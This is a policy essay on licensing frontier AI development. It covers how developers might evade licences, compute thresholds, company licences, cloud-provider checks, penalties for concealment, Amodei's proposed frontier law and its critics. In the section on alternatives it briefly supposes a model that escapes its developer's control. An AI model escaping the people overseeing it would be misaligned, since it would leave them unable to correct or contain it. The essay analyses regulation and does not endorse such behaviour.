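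If the United States and China agreed to license training only on their own territory, developers could still train large models elsewhere. About a tenth of the world's computing power is in other countries. That is roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete about 20 training runs a month of 10^26 operations each. The agreement would also have to cover chips in those countries, for example by requiring data centres to check for a licence before renting out a large cluster.

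An agreement without China could still keep American and European developers from moving to the Gulf or Southeast Asia, but it would not cover Chinese laboratories or the open-weight models they publish.

Each member would also be tempted to make exceptions, since a country that quietly tolerated unlicensed training could attract investment from the others. The Nuclear Suppliers Group faced the same problem with far fewer commercial customers, and its members still exempted India. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access to the leading models. Such guarantees could help sustain a licensing agreement, because a government that trusted its access would have less reason to fund a rival or shelter a developer avoiding the licence.

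## Licence designs that reduce displacement

A government acting alone cannot make other countries require a licence, but it decides what its own licence costs, what the licence is worth and what happens to developers who avoid it. These choices change different parts of the condition for staying licensed, R_L − C ≥ R_U − pF − T. Earnings with a licence, minus compliance costs, must at least match earnings without one, minus expected penalties and the extra costs of operating unlicensed. No government has tried these designs on frontier AI, so the evidence comes mostly from other markets.

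### How many developers to cover

A narrow scope removes the licensing cost for every developer below the threshold. Suppose a licensing procedure costs $5 million. At late-2026 compute rental prices, it would add 25% to the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations, but only 0.25% to the cost of a run of 10^27.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, criticized a draft bill in October 2026 for setting its threshold at 10^25 FLOPs of training compute. He wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he later said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the compute used for the leading models. If the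 leading models' training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, it passed 10^25 FLOPs a little over three years earlier.

A narrow scope leaves smaller models unchecked, including some that better algorithms have made dangerous. The drug evidence also suggests that a rule should cover every close substitute at once. Australia restricted all low-strength codeine and saw little displacement, whereas generic oxycodone remained available when OxyContin's formula changed. A licence could cover few companies and still apply to every company that offers a similar dangerous ability.

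### Deadlines, criteria and the regulator's capacity

Delay is part of C, and so is uncertainty of the kind that the secret American review framework creates. A fixed deadline reduces both.

A deadline for reviewing models needs a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release a model if its testing ran late, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to test models on time. If five laboratories each submitted six models a year, and each model took one team 45 days to test, CAISI would need about four teams. With two teams, it would finish 16 reviews a year, and the other 14 models would be released untested.

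If applications were refused rather than approved whenever the agency missed its deadline, an underfunded agency could halt the industry, and developers would have a strong reason to leave. A compromise would let the agency extend the deadline once, with written reasons, for models that did badly in early tests.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt that the government has the capacity for heavy AI regulation. When they wrote, no agency had the position or the resources to audit AI systems, and experts did not agree on how to measure qualities such as fairness. CAISI has since started testing models, which partly addresses the lack of resources. The lack of agreed measures is harder to fix, and it matters more for licensing than for disclosure because a licensing official has to decide whether a model passes.

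Publishing the licensing criteria lets developers estimate their chances of approval and lets outsiders criticise weak standards. It also lets developers train models to pass the tests, but a regulator can limit this by publishing the standard and not the individual test questions.

### Licensing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. The law might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

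One argument against basing licences on training compute is that it has become a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Training compute is also hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed runs, or the computing used to generate training data. Developers could exploit those rules to keep a model just under the threshold.

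A company licence reduces C for a developer with many products. If each model licence cost $5 million, licensing ten models a year would cost $50 million. One $15 million review of the company's security and procedures, plus a $1 million test for each model, would cost $25 million. The company would also gain nothing by shrinking a single training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say which duties the law should impose, so a licence is only one possible use of their idea.

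Regulators would have to keep the per-model tests, because a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model. A licence requirement triggered by spending would miss a small firm that discovered a much cheaper way to train. Larger firms might shift spending to affiliates unless the law counted it together with their own.

### Making a licence worth having

Governments can also raise R_L. The start-up in the earlier example would pay at most $4 million to comply, so a $5 million procedure would drive it out. If licence holders received $2 million of free computing, it would stay. Government contracts open only to licence holders would work the same way, as would access to a larger market, which may have helped keep Canada's cannabis growers licensed.

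These rewards cost public money and do nothing to attract criminals or most hobbyists. They could also entrench the companies that qualify first.

Limited liability is a more dangerous reward because it benefits the least safe developers most. A developer with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage would value full protection from lawsuits at about $10 million, while a developer ten times safer would value it at $1 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses his position.

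### Duties on clouds and hosts

Cloud companies could check for a licence before renting out a large cluster. That would raise p, the chance of catching a secret training run. It would also raise T, because an unlicensed developer would have to find chips elsewhere. Because computing power is concentrated, the authority would have few firms to supervise.

The same approach is weaker against finished models. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio. The FCC shut down one station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. "Pirate AI" would be even easier to set up, since capable models are free to download. The comparison may understate the problem, because FCC vehicles can trace a radio signal and a model running on a private computer doesn't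 broadcast one. An unlicensed service with many customers is easier to find, since it needs an address and a way to take payment.

If large hosts had to remove open-weight models, some users would move to foreign hosts or private machines, where investigators would have fewer records. Requiring hosts to keep records and remove only models with proven dangerous abilities would displace fewer users, though it would leave more models in circulation.

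### Open and academic developers

A university laboratory or volunteer group has little licensed revenue to protect, so even a modest C can drive it out of the licensed system. Exempting all such developers keeps them lawful, but the authority then knows no more about them than if they had gone underground. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. The central trade-off in licence design is that the exemption that prevents the most displacement can also leave the most dangerous work legal and unsupervised.

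A lighter licensing path for small developers can reduce the conflict between catching dangerous models and keeping developers in the regulated system. Suppose there are 200 small developers, and two have models that could help someone make a pathogen. Full licences at $5 million each would cost them $1 billion in total, and most would leave. A complete exemption would miss the two dangerous models. If every developer registered and paid $50,000 to test for a few dangerous abilities, testing would cost $10 million in total, and only those whose models failed would need a full licence. Someone with bad intentions might still not register, but the others would have little reason to hide.

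There is some reason to want amateurs to work openly. Guha and colleagues recall the alarm over do-it-yourself biology around 2010. A Wilson Center study later found that most participants were still learning the basics, and that the field's openness made it very unlikely that bad actors could infiltrate it. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because a model is much easier to copy than laboratory skill.

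Whether a model qualifies for lighter licensing requirements should depend on what it can do, not on who made it. European law already takes a somewhat similar approach to open-source models. If a model's weights will be released openly, its capabilities have to be tested before release.

### Penalties for hiding

Fines tied to global revenue are large for large companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, calls for such fines, along with published risk reports and independent evaluation. The fines would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). But a start-up with no revenue would pay almost nothing. Losing access to rented chips, or prosecution of executives who knowingly conceal a training run, would deter it more.

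The fine should also be higher for developers that conceal a violation than for those that report it. Suppose a developer realises that it should have applied for a licence, and has a 10% chance of being caught if it hides this. If every violation carries a $50 million fine, confessing costs $50 million and hiding costs $5 million on average. If the fine for a late application is only $100,000, confessing is much cheaper than hiding. Some developers would abuse this by waiting until someone noticed, so the lower fine should be available only before an investigation begins.

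### Amodei's proposal

Amodei published an outline for a frontier AI law on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles instead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reproduces much of their wording:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
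- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
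- Once models reached set levels of ability, companies could not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Amodei prefers these ability thresholds to a cap on the computing power used for research into better models, because the thresholds reward companies for making models safer. Parekh calls the thresholds and the testing rules, which can block training, close to a "license to train".

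Much of the licence's design should limit displacement. Parekh reports that the licence would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which have the most to lose by leaving. Evaluators working inside these companies, as bank supervisors do in banks, could also notice dangerous work that a compute threshold would miss. A defined process would reduce uncertainty, especially if the law set deadlines.

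Other parts of the proposal could increase displacement. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, so a developer might face several standards at once. Blocking a company's training also removes the licensed revenue that keeps it from leaving, so this power needs strong enforcement. Yet the five principles place duties on developers, not on the cloud companies that could help detect evasion.

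The waiting period costs less in sales than a release delay of the same length, because the company could sell the model in the meantime, but it sets the company back more in the race between laboratories. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If each day of waiting shortened that lead by a day, 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of it. Companies would therefore be tempted to break the rule internally, where only the evaluators could catch them, or to improve models in steps too small to count as "significantly" more capable.

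Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the wait is too short. His group's model predicts that the wait would add a median of about two months to the time needed to develop AI that can match the best human researchers, even if it applied to every small improvement. He wants a longer slowdown under an international agreement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

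### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that these costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Writing for Brookings, a former chairman of the FCC makes a similar argument from experience. The agency oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, which the former chairman says came to protect the holders' business more than the public. But the airwaves are scarce, so one station's licence excludes another, whereas an AI authority could license every company that met its standard.

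Karpf and Sacks both distrust Amodei, but for opposite reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

The narrow scope is the best reply to Sacks, since a firm making small custom models would not need a licence. He might not trust that promise, because a fixed threshold like the one in the October draft covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that small models can be dangerous too. This is awkward for supporters of licensing, because exempting small models answers the charge of capture but leaves that danger in place.

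Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of seeking regulatory capture. His opposition to a liability shield is some evidence against this, because a company seeking protection would probably want one. Whatever its motives, Anthropic could still benefit from a rule that cost smaller rivals proportionally more.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

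If courts treat model weights as speech, requiring a licence to publish them could be a prior restraint. Two judges reached that conclusion about encryption code in the *Bernstein* opinion, which was later withdrawn. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship systems to provide a quick decision and prompt court review, and to place the burden of proof on the government. A law that treated a missed deadline as a refusal would be hard to reconcile with those safeguards.

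Courts would probably accept limits on running a commercial AI service more readily than limits on publishing weights. That difference could cause displacement, because a developer refused a licence to sell access might publish the model instead, and no one could ever recall it.

An agency also needs authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear congressional authorisation for regulatory decisions of great economic and political importance, so a president could not safely create a mandatory licence by executive order. The legal research group LawAI objects that the government has been acting against AI companies under doubtful powers and without due process, and it wants Congress to legislate. One candidate bill is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan negotiated.

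### Alternatives to licensing

| Approach | Why fewer developers would leave | Who could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | They can release a model without waiting | Firms with few assets, anonymous publishers and many foreign developers |
| Disclosure | Reporting usually costs little | Developers that lie or stay below the reporting threshold |
| Rules on use | Building a model needs no permission | Criminals, and users whom nobody inspects |
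| Defences against misuse | They place no duties on developers | Attackers who find an unprotected target or supplier |

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. The European Union's new strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026, and under them a producer can owe damages even if it was not careless. Amodei wants liability as well as regulation. Liability has limits, because lawsuits come after the harm and no start-up could pay for a catastrophe.

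A disclosure rule probably displaces fewer developers than any other rule that applies to them directly. It also does the least to stop a company from releasing a model after reporting a danger. Guha and colleagues recommend reporting of harmful incidents, partly because regulators still know too little about the risks to set good standards.

Rules on how AI is used shift the burden to customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such rules can be as costly as rules on models, because every business that uses AI may have to comply. Brookings favours standards for a product's effects. For example, the FCC limits a talking toy's radio emissions without telling the manufacturer how to build the toy.

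Defences work no matter which model an attacker uses. Guha and colleagues suggest that if open models are spreading faster than laboratories able to make pathogens, governments may do better to control the laboratories and their suppliers. Buyers could still look for suppliers in countries with weaker checks. Defences also need a known point of attack, and they would not help much against a model that escaped its developer's control. A narrow licence could cover that risk while defences protect against abilities that have already spread.

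### Early signs of displacement

An authority needs to measure unlicensed activity before the licence takes effect. Otherwise, it could mistake activity that already existed for displacement, as critics of legal cannabis sometimes do.

| What to measure | What a change could mean | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs just below the threshold | Developers are trimming runs to avoid a licence | Better algorithms need less computing |
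| Large chip purchases or rentals without a matching licence | Someone is training in secret | The chips are serving customers |
| Withdrawn applications, and what the applicants did next | Developers are stopping or moving | Their businesses failed |
| New data centres and research jobs abroad | Investment is relocating | Power or staff are cheaper there |
| Price and availability of resold access | Refused customers are using resellers | Providers are offering more free credits |
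| Time before open-weight models match a restricted ability | The licence is buying less time | Open-weight developers have improved independently |

Suppose 10 training runs a year were less than 10% below the planned threshold before the law, and 25 are afterwards. If the number of much smaller runs hasn't changed, developers may have trimmed about 15 runs a year to stay under the threshold. Comparing these counts with those in countries that have no threshold would help to rule out a general change in training methods as the cause.

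Counts of users would be misleading, as the gap between players and revenue in Dutch gambling showed. The authority should track computing power and dangerous abilities separately, and test popular unlicensed models itself. It could also buy resold access undercover to see how easily a refused customer can still get access.

Researchers who cannot prosecute developers should ask those who leave the licensing system why they left. If most blame the wait for a licence, the authority can hire more reviewers. If most left after being refused one, faster reviews won't bring them back, and the authority should look first at where their chips and staff have gone.
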